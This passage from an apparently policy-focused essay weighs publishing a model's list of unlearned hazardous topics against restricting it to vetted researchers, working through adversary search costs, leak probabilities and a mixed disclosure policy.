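| A skilled adversary | All 12 topics, with a base model to question about them | An uncertain list of gaps from testing the model |
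| An independent researcher without access | Everything needed to repeat the work and find mistakes | Public test scores |
| The government institute and vetted researchers | All 12 topics and the base model | All 12 topics and the base model |

Naming the eight public topics does almost no harm, so the risk of publishing the forget set comes from the other four. Suppose there are 64 topics in all and the one useful to an adversary is among those four. An adversary who has ruled out the public topics would need 28.5 tries on average to find it among the remaining 56, but only 2.5 if the four names were published. If the useful topic is one of the public eight, publishing the forget set doesn't reduce the number of tries.

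Publishing the base model adds a separate risk because it gives everyone access to the removed knowledge. A developer could avoid this by publishing the list but not the base model. An adversary would then know the four topics but would have to find the content elsewhere.

The second policy gives the public much less to check. If the specialists were wrong about one of their four topics, 50 people might notice instead of thousands. Biologists outside the group would see the model fail on legitimate questions without knowing whether the developer intended it. Researchers in countries or institutions that the developer doesn't trust couldn't examine its choices.

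Vetted access also becomes less secure as more people receive it. If each of the 50 researchers has an independent 1% chance of leaking the list each year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% in the first year and 78% within three years. With ten researchers, these figures fall to about 10% and 26%. After a leak, the public has the same list it would have had if the developer had published it at the start, but any mistakes in it have gone uncorrected for longer. The second policy therefore mainly delays public release, and the delay tends to be longer when few people have access.

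A developer could combine the two policies by publishing the eight topics and restricting the four. SecureDNA similarly shows a company which part of an order matched a public hazard but hides the rest of its list. Outside researchers could then repeat and criticise most of the work, and only the four unlisted topics would depend on the discretion of vetted people. An adversary would learn that the developer had removed something it wouldn't name, but might have suspected that already if they knew the company had its own biologists.
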